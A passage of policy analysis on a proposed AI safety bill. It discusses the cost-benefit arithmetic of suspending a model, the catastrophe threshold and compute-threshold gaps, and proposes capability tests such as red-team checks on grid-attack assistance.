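If the model would have brought society $10 million a day in benefits, a full suspension would cost $1.35 billion. Valuing each life at $10 million, that equals 135 lives, so the suspension would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of an attack that killed 10,000 people by more than 1.35 percentage points. For human extinction, lowering the chance by one in 59 million would be enough, counting only people alive today. But the bill, like California's SB 53, sets its threshold for catastrophe at about 50 deaths, and preventing 50 deaths would not justify this suspension even if they were otherwise certain. The Secretary could reduce the cost by restricting only the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

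Another problem is that the independent assessors would have to judge whether a developer had reduced the risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. This standard is ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which requires a probability that nobody can yet calculate. For the worst dangers, a better standard would be a specific test, such as whether outside experts can get the model to help them attack a power grid despite its safeguards.

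The computing threshold also leaves a gap, because even an emergency order would not cover a dangerous model trained with fewer operations. The regulator could raise the threshold as larger models proved safe, but the summary mentions no power to lower it. Lawmakers could close the gap by adding a capability test, so that the strictest tier also covered any smaller model that could reliably guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. Most AI would remain under ordinary law, because a sepsis detector or a translation tool could not do this.
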